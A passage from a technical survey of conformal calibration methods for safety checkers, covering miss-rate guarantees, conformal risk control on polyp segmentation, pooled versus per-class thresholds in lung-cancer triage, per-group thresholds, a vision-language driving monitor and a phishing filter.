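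They then tested the umbrella algorithm with six ways of training the checker, on 1,000 datasets from each of two simulated populations. They used half of the priority class, about 250 cases, for calibration. With α and δ both at 5%, between 2.0% and 3.6% of thresholds broke the target, close to the 3.1% that the binomial formula predicts for 250 cases. The training method made almost no difference. Splitting the data several times and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers lowered the failure rate further, to 0.5% or less with 15 splits. The proof covers only a single split, so the evidence for the vote is experimental.

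The training method affects the false-alarm rate. On gene data from 498 neuroblastoma tumours, Tong and colleagues counted a high-risk tumour classed as lower-risk as a miss, and set α and δ to 10%. With a form of logistic regression, the umbrella algorithm cut the average miss rate from 9.4% under the default threshold to 4.5%, but raised the false-alarm rate from 3.8% to 6.5%. With naive Bayes, a cruder method, the miss rate was 1.9%, but the algorithm flagged 76% of the lower-risk tumours.

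### Clopper–Pearson and looser bounds

The umbrella algorithm is closely related to the Clopper–Pearson confidence limit, a standard method from 1934. If a checker with a fixed threshold misses c of n unsafe cases, the one-sided upper limit is the miss rate p at which c or fewer misses would have probability exactly δ. The algorithm picks the highest candidate threshold whose limit is at most α, counting the k − 1 calibration scores below that threshold as misses. In the installer's example, four misses out of 200 give a 95% limit of 4.5% and five give 5.2%, so the algorithm allows four. With no misses, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), which gives the earlier figure of 9.5% for 30 perfect results.

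Luo and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound that adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the sample's miss rate. With 200 unsafe cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so even a threshold with no misses fails a 5% target, and the installer is left with a threshold that blocks everything. Meeting the target requires at least 600 unsafe cases with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 59 with the tighter bound.

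The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality has a slightly wider margin than Hoeffding's inequality, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), because it covers every possible threshold at once. At a 5% target, it needs at least 738 unsafe cases. With 1,000 cases, it allows 7 misses, while Hoeffding's inequality allows 11 and the exact binomial rule allows 38.

For a single alarm threshold, the exact Clopper–Pearson limit takes a fraction of a second to calculate, so there is little reason to accept the extra false alarms that come with the looser bounds. The usual argument for those bounds is that they are easier to compute. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding when a language model should answer a question, offers both kinds because the Clopper–Pearson limit takes more computing when there are many thresholds to check. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (2026) describes Hoeffding's bound as easier to compute but generally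 weaker in moderate samples. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, compared the exact limit with two more refined alternatives on 21 combinations of language model and checker, and neither alternative did better on any of them. Both alternatives are useful for graded losses, where the binomial formula no longer applies.

### Choosing between the two guarantees

A manufacturer that ships one threshold with every camera is in the fleet operator's position and needs the high-confidence guarantee, whereas a network that recalibrates each site often can rely more on the average. How much the choice matters depends on the amount of data. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, tabulates both rules, and for a 5% target and δ = 5% the comparison is as follows:

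| Unsafe calibration cases | Misses allowed, average rule | Misses allowed, high-confidence rule | 95% upper limit on the miss rate under the average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 499 | 463 | 5.4% |

An operator who uses the average rule should be prepared for a true miss rate of almost 9% with 100 cases, or up to 6.2% with 1,000. With 1,000 cases, the stricter high-confidence rule would lower YOLOv8n's average miss rate from about 5% to 3.9%, probably with only a small increase in false alarms. A fixed threshold of 0.25 gave that detector a miss rate of 4.3% with 2.4% false alarms, only 0.1 points more false alarms than at the calibrated 5% target. An operator with 1,000 cases therefore has good reason to choose the high-confidence rule even when nobody requires it, and the rule also satisfies the average guarantee at these settings.

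The stated confidence can fail if the operator deploys only some of the thresholds that calibration produces. Balaji shows this for checkers of language-model reasoning, using a procedure that bounds the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The procedure may decline to issue a threshold. In one simulated setting, it issued one in 0.4% of calibration draws, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the target error rate. The procedure still met its stated confidence because declining counts as a success. In general, the failure rate among issued thresholds is at most δ divided by the probability of issuing one, where 1 − δ is the stated confidence.

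The umbrella algorithm always gives a usable rank once n reaches the minimum, but an installer can reintroduce the selection problem by measuring false alarms after calibration and installing the alarm only if there are few enough. If one calibration set in five passes this check and δ is 5%, up to a quarter of the installed alarms could miss more fires than the target allows. The check also favours these alarms, because an unusually high threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

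Tong, Feng and Li also note the limitation that the unsafe examples must be independent draws from one distribution. Camera images often violate this assumption. Sandireddy noticed that two of the missed D-Fire images were near-duplicates, and footage from a fixed camera contains many more. If an installer's 200 images are ten frames from each of 20 fires, the calibration set is effectively closer to 20 independent examples than to 200. Keeping one frame per fire restores independence. The 20 remaining images are enough for the average guarantee at a 5% target but far too few for the high-confidence guarantee.

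## Polyp segmentation and graded misses

A program that outlines polyps (growths in the gut that can become cancerous) has to get their extent right, because a doctor who trusts an outline that is too small may leave tissue behind. A fire alarm, by contrast, succeeds if it sounds for an image with a fire in it, even if the detector drew its box in the wrong place. Angelopoulos and colleagues used polyp segmentation to demonstrate conformal risk control (CRC), which bounds the average of a graded loss rather than the rate of yes-or-no misses.

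### Grading the miss

Their segmentation model, PraNet, scores each pixel of a colonoscopy image for how likely it is to show a polyp, and the program marks every pixel that scores t or above. If any unmarked polyp pixel counts as a miss, then marking 1,900 pixels of a 2,000-pixel polyp is a failure, and t must be low enough for the program to mark even the faintest edge of nearly every polyp. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) calls this requirement too restrictive for segmentation. A miss could instead mean that the program marked none of the polyp, but then marking a single pixel of it would count as a success.

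CRC avoids the choice by setting the loss to the share of the polyp's pixels that score below t. The two outcomes above then have losses of 5% and 99.95%. The loss is defined only for images that contain a polyp, so these are the unsafe cases, and n is the number of such images.

A doctor could also count a miss when more than 20% of a polyp is unmarked. The loss is then yes-or-no again, and the rank rule from the driver warnings works if each image's score is the highest threshold that still marks at least 80% of the polyp. But missing 21% of a polyp then counts the same as missing all of it.

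### The CRC rule

Let L_i(t) be the loss on calibration image i, and let B be the largest loss possible, which is 1 for polyps. CRC picks the least strict setting, here the highest t, for which

(n/(n + 1)) × (average calibration loss at t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Multiplying by n + 1 shows that the calibration losses may add up to at most α(n + 1) − B. With 1,000 images and a 10% target, the limit is equivalent to missing 99.1 whole polyps, or an average of 9.91% of polyp pixels per image. The rule subtracts B to account for the new image, which it treats as completely missed because its loss is unknown. If no threshold qualifies, the program marks every pixel. That happens when n is below B/α − 1, so a 10% target requires at least nine images, the same as for a simple flag.

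### Why the average loss stays below the target

The proof compares the chosen threshold, t̂, with t*, the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 images, including the new one, is at most α. Such a threshold exists because marking every pixel brings the loss to zero, but t* can't be calculated in practice because the new image's loss is unknown.

Because the loss is bounded, t̂ is at least as strict as t*. The new image's true loss is at most B, so any threshold that passes the CRC rule also keeps the average loss over all n + 1 images at or below α. Since t* is the highest threshold that does so, t̂ ≤ t*.

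The loss is monotone because a stricter threshold marks more pixels and can never miss more of a polyp. The new image's loss at t̂ is therefore no larger than its loss at t*.

The value of t* does not depend on the order of the n + 1 images. Given the unordered collection, the new image is equally likely to be any one of them, because the images are exchangeable. Its expected loss at t* is therefore their average loss at t*, which is at most α, so its expected loss at t̂ is also at most α.

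The rule is only slightly conservative with large samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) for i.i.d. images whose losses are never negative and have no jump at any threshold fixed in advance. They also prove that no better lower bound holds in general.

With a loss of 1 for a missed unsafe case and 0 for a caught one, CRC gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction, so it has no advantage when each case only needs to be flagged or passed. The budget allows at most α(n + 1) − 1 misses. The number of misses is whole, so the limit is k − 1, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The highest threshold with k − 1 calibration scores below it is s(k), the split conformal threshold.

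### Results on 1,781 images

Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled five public collections of polyp images (Kvasir, Hyper-Kvasir, CVC-ColonDB, CVC-ClinicDB and ETIS-Larib). They calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% target, measured the loss on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The mean loss was 9.87%, between the proven limits of 9.8% and 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. The mean loss was also below the target, by 0.04 points or less, on three other tasks with graded losses: labelling the objects in photographs, placing images in a hierarchy of categories, and answering questions.

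The spread across splits also shows how uneven the loss is between images. With these sample sizes, a standard deviation of 1.14 points across splits implies a standard deviation of about 24 points across single images. A loss between 0 and 1 with a mean of 10% can have a standard deviation of at most 30 points, and reaches it only if every polyp is either fully marked or fully missed. Much of the 10% must therefore come from polyps that the program mostly or completely missed, rather than from a thin rim missed on every polyp. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) also found large differences between polyp images under a single CRC threshold, and narrowed them by adapting the threshold to the predicted size of the polyp. Combes and colleagues warn more generally that images with rare kinds of object can have a high loss even when the overall average is on target.

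*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that CRC's guarantee holds only on average. If many hospitals each calibrated once on their own 1,000 images like these, their true average losses would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points, and a little under half of them would be above 10%.

Strict targets cause many false positives here. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on four of the collections. With a 1% target, the calibrated program wrongly marked up to 80% of the healthy pixels, which makes the outline close to useless. They reduced these false positives by retraining PraNet with the calibration step built in. They used half of each batch of training images to set the threshold as CRC would, and the other half to measure the false positives at that threshold, which training then reduced. They set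 the final threshold on a fresh calibration set, so the guarantee still held. False positives fell by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target.

### Weighting misses by severity

CRC is most useful when some misses are worse than others. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, applied it to a model that suggests drugs for hospital patients. They gave each prescribed drug that the model left out a severity of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how far it was from the closest suggested drug in a standard classification of medicines. At targets of 12.5%, 25% and 35%, the average severity on test patients was 12.2%, 24.4% and 34.7%.

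This loss never exceeds the unweighted share of missed drugs, so the same numerical target always allows an equal or shorter list. The list can be shorter partly because a 12.5% limit on severity permits more missed drugs than a 12.5% limit on misses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weights. A drug's place in the classification reflects its use and chemistry, but a close relative of the right drug may still be wrong for a patient allergic to it.

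*CHOIR* (2026) predicts how badly people are injured in road crashes. It weights each omitted injury level by its cost, divides by the largest cost to keep the loss between 0 and 1, and applies CRC. In a special case that counts only fatal crashes, the loss was about 0.3% on test data from Texas. This loss is P(fatal and omitted), and since fatal crashes are rare, 0.3% of all crashes could be a large share of the fatal ones.

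Extreme weights also use up the allowed risk. If an ordinary miss has weight 1 and the worst miss has weight 100, then B is 100. With 1,000 calibration cases, the term added for the unseen case is about 0.1, so any target below that can be met only by flagging everything.

### Losses that can rise as the checker gets stricter

The middle step of the proof fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. One example is the share of marked pixels that are healthy, which can go up or down as t falls. Any loss that penalizes false alarms as well as misses has the same problem.

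Angelopoulos and colleagues show with an artificial example that the failure can be as bad as the loss allows. There are m candidate thresholds plus a strictest setting that never has any loss. At each of the m candidates, every case has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of its loss at the other candidates. All m are equally bad, but with enough of them, one will look good on the calibration set by luck, and the rule will choose it. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, write the resulting expected loss as

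p(1 − (1 − q)^m),

where q is the chance that a single bad candidate passes. With 20 calibration cases, a 20% target and p = 50%, a candidate passes if it has at most three losses, which gives q ≈ 0.13%. The expected loss is 6% with 100 candidates, 36% with 1,000 and practically 50% with 10,000. With 100 calibration cases, q is so small that even 10,000 candidates do no harm.

The standard remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original, so a CRC bound on the new loss also holds for the original. The drawback can be large, because a high loss at one very strict threshold then carries over to every looser threshold.

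Aldirawi and colleagues measured this drawback with an object detector on everyday photographs. Their loss weighted missed objects at 65% and a penalty for reporting more than three objects at 35%. At a 33% target, plain CRC reported 5.1 objects per image on average, and CRC with the monotone loss reported 12.6. Plain CRC exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits, but that is normal for a rule that bounds only the average. Its mean loss was close to the target, so the monotone loss seems to have been unnecessary in this case.

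The paper's own alternative keeps the original loss and lowers the target by an amount that grows slowly with the number of candidate thresholds and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. It reported 8.7 objects per image. The guarantee doesn't appear to apply to this experiment, because the proof requires the true average loss at the strictest setting to be below the lowered target. That target was about 29%, and the measured loss at that setting was about 32%. The reduction is also too large for strict targets. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, it is 5.6 percentage points, which is more than a 5% target.

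The correction can be far smaller when the loss changes smoothly. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, separates the CRC proof into two parts. The first shows that monotonicity guarantees that adding or removing one case cannot make the chosen setting worse on average, and the second shows that this stability keeps the loss below the target. Other stable procedures therefore work too, with a correction equal to their instability. For the share of wrongly marked pixels in the polyp images, Angelopoulos used resampled data to estimate the correction at 0.007 percentage points with 500 calibration images. This estimate has no proven error margin. Learn then Test also handles non-monotone losses, usually with a stricter setting.

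### Using the unspent budget

CRC assumes the unseen case has the maximum loss at every setting, which is often too pessimistic. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to use the allowed loss that this assumption leaves unused. It first proves an exact test of validity, which holds out each of n + 1 cases in turn, calibrates on the rest and records the loss on the held-out case. A rule meets the target for all exchangeable data exactly when these losses add up to at most α(n + 1) for every possible set of n + 1 cases. If they add up to less, the difference can be divided equally among the n + 1 cases and the setting loosened accordingly.

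Their small example has a strictness setting λ between 0 and 1, a target of 50% and two calibration cases. A high-risk case has a loss of 1 − λ and a low-risk case has half that. If both calibration cases are low-risk, CRC sets λ to 0.5. The largest possible loss for a new case is 1 − λ, and using this in place of the fixed B lowers λ to 0.25. If the new case is high-risk, holding out each of the three cases in turn gives losses of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.30. These total 1.35, and the target allows 1.50. Each case gets a third of the remaining 0.15, so the new case's loss may rise by 0.05 and λ can fall to 0.20. A low-risk new case would allow an even lower λ, but the rule has to be safe for both. Further rounds bring λ down towards 0.125.

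The new setting is never stricter than the CRC setting computed from the same calibration set. In an image-labelling test with 50 calibration images and a 15% target, 500 rounds raised the average loss from 14.2% to almost 15.0% and cut the average number of labels per prediction from 10.8 to 8.9. The gain comes from accepting more loss, and some users may prefer to keep the margin. The gain also shrinks as the calibration set grows, since for smooth losses CRC's expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target, or 0.2 percentage points for the 1,000 polyp images. The method also has to check every possible outcome for the new case, which is manageable for 100 labels but much harder for every possible outline of a polyp. For a simple flag with untied scores, the method gains nothing, because the unused part of the allowed loss is always less than one whole miss.

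### Bounding the worst cases

An average loss of 10% can mean that one polyp in ten goes completely unmarked. A user who worries about this can instead limit the average loss among the worst 10% of cases, which is called the conditional value-at-risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether CRC could control this measure, and Yeh and colleagues showed that it can.

They use the fact that, for any cut-off c, the average of the worst 10% of losses is at most the expected value of

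c + max(L − c, 0)/0.10.

This expression never falls when the loss L rises, so it is monotone whenever L is, and ordinary CRC can bound its average. That bound also covers the tail. The user must choose c without looking at the calibration data, for instance by using the training set. A poor choice makes the setting stricter than necessary but does not break the guarantee. Bounding the tail takes more data because the expression magnifies large losses. With c at 0.5, the maximum loss counted for an unseen polyp image rises from 1 to 5.5.

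Yeh and colleagues tested the tail bound on a battery operator who trades electricity using price forecasts. They limited the average of the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of financial losses, and the measured average stayed within the limit at every setting they tried. However, CRC requires a proven maximum loss, and they took theirs from the largest losses in the training and validation data. A price spike beyond any in those data could cause a larger loss, and such spikes are a large part of the reason for controlling the tail.

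## Patient triage with pooled, per-class and per-group thresholds

The driver warnings and fire alarms set their thresholds from unsafe cases alone. Many conformal systems calibrate on safe and unsafe cases together, which bounds the error rate over all cases but may barely limit the miss rate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a system that decides which lung cancer patients need a doctor's review.

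### Releasing patients without review

The unsafe cases are patients who die within 24 months. Li and colleagues trained two models, one on clinical data and one on scan features, using a public collection of 420 patients, 60% of whom had died within that time. They applied the models to 123 patients from another collection, 28 (23%) of whom died. Because mortality was much lower in this group, they also tried a correction that shifts all scores up or down together until the average prediction matches the observed death rate. They fitted the correction on 31 of the 123 patients, calibrated on another 31 and tested on the remaining 61, and repeated this for 200 random splits with a 10% target error rate.

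The system scores two labels for each patient, "death" and "survival". If the model gives a probability of death p, "death" has a strangeness score of 1 − p and "survival" has a score of p. The system keeps every label whose score is at most a threshold q. It releases the patient without review if only "survival" is left, flags the patient as urgent if only "death" is left, and defers to an ordinary review if both or neither are left. With q at 0.6, for example, it releases everyone whose p is below 0.4.

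Pooled calibration sets one q from all 31 calibration patients, and per-class calibration sets a separate q for each label.

| Model and calibration | Patients sent to review | Share of dying patients released |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical, pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical, per class | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Scans, pooled, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% |
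| Scans, pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Scans, per class | 98.0% | 1.9% |

With the clinical model, the correction more than halved the number of reviews, but the system then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Pooled coverage, the share of patients whose true label the system keeps, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that tracked only coverage and workload would have seen an improvement. Yet 14.8% of the released patients died, compared with 23% of the whole group.

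The total error stayed the same because the correction moved the errors from one class to the other. Before the correction, all the errors were on survivors. Afterwards most scores were low, so the true labels in the pool that fit the scores worst were those of patients who died. Dying patients who were released made up 8.9% of all patients, which was nearly all of the 9.0% total error. With the scan model, the correction made almost no difference, and the pooled threshold released 41% of dying patients with or without it. The underlying problem is therefore pooling, and the correction only made it visible.

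### How 95% coverage can miss every unsafe case

If a fraction π of cases is unsafe and pooled coverage is at least 1 − α, then coverage among the unsafe cases is at least

1 − α/π,

or zero if that is negative. For the lung cancer patients this gives 56%, so a valid pooled guarantee allows the system to miss 44% of deaths. The observed 39% is close to that limit.

If unsafe cases are rare enough, a pooled coverage guarantee does not protect them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are unsafe. Pooled coverage of 95% permits 500 errors. A checker that passes every case makes only 200, so it meets the requirement with 98% coverage even though it misses every unsafe case.

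With 2% of cases unsafe, a pooled bound could still enforce a 5% miss rate if its target were 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. The rank rule would then need at least 999 calibration cases, about 20 of them unsafe. Per-class calibration needs 19 unsafe cases for a 5% miss rate, so pooling saves no data. Every false alarm also counts as an error against the much stricter pooled target.

Coverage can also be low for classes that are not rare. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a 65-class image classifier on clip art and tested it on photographs. Pooled coverage was 98%, above the 90% target, but the worst-covered class had 19% coverage.

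### Why per-class thresholds survive a change in prevalence

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, explain why per-class calibration still works when only the class proportions change. However common unsafe cases become, a new one still comes from the same population as the unsafe calibration cases, so its score is exchangeable with theirs. The assumption that only the proportions change is plausible when the model's inputs are symptoms caused by the disease. During an epidemic, more people are ill, but they have much the same symptoms as ill people had before.

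A pooled bound lacks this protection. The corrected clinical system made errors on 39% of patients who died and roughly 0.2% of survivors. If mortality rose from 23% back to 60% and the scores within each class stayed the same, the pooled error would rise from 9% to about 23%, far above the 10% target.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show that weighting can restore the pooled bound. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the new share of its class divided by the old share. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends weighting when a hospital knows the new proportions, for instance from past patient records. If the hospital has to estimate them from unlabelled data, the proof holds only in the limit of large samples. Even with exact weights, the guarantee is pooled, so all the errors can still fall on the patients who die.

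### The infinite threshold

Per-class calibration released few dying patients, mainly because it released hardly anyone. A 10% target requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, but the 31 calibration patients included only seven on average, and 77% of random splits had eight or fewer. With so few deaths, the required rank doesn't exist, and the usual convention sets q for "death" to infinity. No strangeness score exceeds infinity, so the system always keeps "death" as a possible label and can never release a patient, which is equivalent to a block-all threshold on suspicion scores.

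Li and colleagues ran another 1,000 splits with the clinical model. On average, the system released 4.8% of patients and missed 2.0% of deaths. Only about 23% of splits allowed any release, so in those splits the system must have released about a fifth of patients and missed between 8% and 9% of deaths on average, which is within the 10% target.

Li and colleagues then enlarged the calibration set to 61 patients, which gave a usable threshold in 99% of splits, but the system still sent 85% of patients to review. They attribute this to the shortage of deaths. The model's weak ranking probably also contributed. It ranked a dying patient above a survivor only 69% of the time, and more calibration data would not improve that.

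A hospital with 23% mortality would need 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of including nine deaths, and 72 for a 99% chance. These figures depend only on mortality and the target. The miss and review rates are less certain to apply to other hospitals, because every split reused the same 123 patients. Li and colleagues had also excluded 88 patients with incomplete data or follow-up that ended too early.

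### When the unsafe cases themselves change

Per-class calibration fails if the mix of unsafe cases changes. Suppose 90% of unsafe cases are obvious and the checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and the checker misses 41% of those. The overall miss rate is 5%. If subtle cases grow to half of the unsafe cases, the miss rate rises to 21%, even though the checker, the threshold and the prevalence are unchanged.

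Methods that assume a pure change in prevalence can fail badly for this reason. Li and colleagues tested one for comparison, and with the scan model it released 92% of patients, including 85% of those who died. The released patients who died alone made up about 19% of all patients, nearly double the 10% error that the method should have allowed. With the clinical model, it sent every patient to review.

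Han and colleagues found that reusing per-class thresholds in a new setting sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes not at all. In the test on photographs, these thresholds raised the worst class's coverage from 19% to 86%. When the researchers applied a system that recognises human actions to recordings from a different sensor, the worst class had almost no coverage with either kind of threshold.

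Unlabelled data from the new setting are not enough to predict which will happen. Han and colleagues prove that two populations can contain the same inputs, differ only in which inputs belong to a class, and so need different thresholds. Any rule that covers both populations must be more cautious than necessary on one. The alternatives are to justify an assumption about what has changed or to label new cases of every class.

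### Separate thresholds for ten hospitals

A guarantee for the unsafe class as a whole can still allow high miss rates for some groups within it. If ten hospitals each supply a tenth of the unsafe cases, a checker that misses half of them at one hospital and none at the others has an overall miss rate of 5%. Vovk makes the same point with a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could object to the figure.

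The simplest remedy is to set each hospital's threshold from its own unsafe cases. For a 5% target, the minimum numbers are as follows:

| Guarantee | Unsafe cases per hospital | Total for ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate at each hospital | 19 | 190 |
| 95% confidence for each hospital separately | 59 | 590 |
| 95% confidence for all ten together | 104 | 1,040 |

With 59 cases each, every hospital has just under a 5% chance of failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten fails is about 39%. Lowering each hospital's chance to 0.5% brings the combined chance back to about 5%, and requires 104 cases per hospital (ln 0.005 / ln 0.95, rounded up). These minimums put each threshold at the lowest calibration score, so a hospital that wants fewer false alarms needs more cases.

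Random collection requires more labelled cases when groups are unequal in size. If one hospital supplies 1% of the unsafe cases, about 10,400 unsafe cases are needed to find 104 from that hospital. Han and colleagues simulated such imbalance with 345 classes, labelling as many cases in total as would suffice if all classes were equally common. With a ten-to-one imbalance between classes, 59% of the thresholds were infinite.

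Per-group thresholds are harder to apply when the groups are harm types. A patient's hospital or a message's language is available before the checker decides, so it can look up the right threshold. A request's harm type, such as fraud or weapon building, usually isn't available in advance, because identifying it is part of the checker's task. To pass a request, the checker must rule out every harm type, so a checker with a single score has to use the lowest of the ten thresholds. The bound then holds for each type, but the type hardest to detect determines the false-alarm rate for everyone.

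### Overlapping and tiny groups

Many cases belong to several groups, such as a Spanish-speaking patient at a particular hospital. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the most cautious threshold among a case's groups. If the threshold is 0.40 for Spanish speakers and 0.30 for the hospital, the checker flags this patient if their score is 0.30 or above. Using a lower threshold than a group requires cannot increase that group's misses, but it causes extra false alarms, which increase with the number of groups a case belongs to.

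Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, waste less of the allowed error. They build each threshold as a sum with one term for every group the case belongs to, and fit all the terms together. Applied to unsafe cases, their bound puts each group's average miss rate at or below α, and at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × (group's share of the unsafe cases))

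below it. With ten groups and 10,000 unsafe cases, a group that makes up 10% of them has a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. For a group that makes up 1%, the gap can be ten points, so at a 5% target the checker might flag every case in it. A randomised version removes the gap. The user must choose the groups in advance, and the method refits the thresholds for each new case. For a single calibration set the guarantee is looser. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds each group's shortfall by an amount that grows as the group's share shrinks.

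Finer groups are worth using only with enough data. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, fit the terms once for all new cases and allow groups that depend on the label as well as the input. They tested their method on online comments with 16 overlapping groups, formed from eight demographic attributes and whether the comment was toxic. Plain per-class calibration came closer to the target error rates with an average of 250 calibration comments per group, but their method did better above 500.

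If a group has too few cases even for the average guarantee, the operator can send all of its cases to review or merge it with similar groups. If the operator merges groups, the guarantee covers only the merged group as a whole, and the operator must choose which groups to merge without looking at the calibration scores.

Another option is to lower the target where the data or the checker cannot support a strict one. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) does this for a system that deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. With a pooled 90% guarantee of error-free answers, the system deleted most of the text and left errors more often in answers on subjects that were probably scarce in the model's training data. The paper's method instead chooses a confidence level for each question, such as 63% for one about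 the shingles vaccine, and keeps those levels accurate within chosen groups.

### Why no method can protect every input

The most extreme version of per-group thresholds would treat every input as its own group. Vovk proved in 2012 that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the data, adapting a lemma from Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). If no exact input ever recurs, a system that guarantees 95% coverage at each input must keep each possible label with probability at least 95% at almost every input.

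Calibration data cannot rule out a very small region of unsafe inputs. For any input x that seems safe, we can imagine a second world that is identical except that all inputs very close to x are unsafe. If that region is small enough, a calibration set will almost never contain a case from it, so the data look the same in both worlds. The checker must flag x at least 95% of the time in the second world, and since the data look the same, it must do so in the first world too. This holds for any x, so the checker flags practically everything.

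This argument does not apply to inputs that recur. If attackers keep sending one identical prompt, an operator can calibrate on past copies of it. It can also help to assume, for example, that danger changes smoothly between similar inputs, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the subgroups. They prove that essentially no method does better than the crude solution of aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. For example, if a fixed checker misses 0.6% of unsafe cases, some subgroup containing 10% of the cases includes all of those misses, so its miss rate is 6%, above the 5% allowed. Useful guarantees therefore need a limited collection of groups chosen beforehand.

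### A driving monitor with local thresholds

A checker can still adapt its threshold to each input if its guarantee only needs to hold on average. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks a car's planned path before the car follows it. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, receives a front-camera picture with the path drawn on it. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision in the CARLA driving simulator.

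The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to produce the suspicion score. They also reduced the activations to positions on a two-dimensional map, where similar scenes should lie close together. To set the local threshold for a new scene, the monitor gives more weight to unsafe calibration scenes nearby on the map, then finds the score below which 10% of the total weight lies.

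The local threshold has no guarantee, so the researchers corrected it with a separate set of 856 unsafe frames. They subtracted the local threshold from each frame's suspicion score and applied the rank rule to the differences. At a 10% target, the rule selects the 85th lowest difference, which the monitor adds to every local threshold. If the unsafe frames are exchangeable, a new one has at most a 10% chance of being missed, because a miss requires a difference below the selected one. This is the ordinary per-class guarantee, which holds on average over unsafe frames, so the miss rate can exceed 10% in some scenes or even in whole regions of the map.

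The test used 15,321 frames from scenarios not used in calibration, and 2,489 of these frames were unsafe. The table gives results for two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2.

| Monitor | Unsafe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | False alarms (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Local, with one correction for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
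| Per-class threshold, same for all scenes | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Local and per class | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full method came close to the intended 90%, but the proof does not explain this result because it assumes exchangeability. That assumption failed because frames from one drive resemble each other and the test scenarios were new. Under exchangeability the single per-class threshold would also have flagged about 90%, but it fell 12.5 points short with Qwen and 9.5 points short with Cosmos.

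The results also do not establish that local thresholds are better. They caught more unsafe frames but raised many more false alarms, and lowering the single threshold would have done both too. Comparing the two monitors at the same miss rate would show whether adapting to the scene reduces false alarms, but Marques and colleagues do not do this. As it stands, the monitor would interrupt about half of all safe driving plans.

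## Phishing filters and control of both error rates

The driving monitor bounds misses but not false alarms. Email filters often need a bound on false alarms instead, because nearly all email is legitimate and someone has to look at whatever the filter flags. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) sets a phishing filter's threshold from legitimate emails alone, which bounds the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. An operator who wants both bounds needs labelled examples of both classes, and one who is also choosing between several checkers has to correct for having compared them.

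### A p-value for each email

The filter compares a new email's suspicion score, s, with the scores of n legitimate emails kept for calibration, and calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration emails that score s or higher) / (n + 1).

This is the rank rule from the driver warnings, reversed and applied to the safe class. If the new email is legitimate and exchangeable with the calibration emails, the chance that p is 1% or less is at most 1%. Flagging every email with p ≤ 1% therefore keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 1%. The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is legitimate.

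Bista and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails. If 12 of them score at least as high as a new email, its p-value is 13/2,001, or 0.65%. The p-value is 1% or less when at most 19 of the 2,000 score that high.

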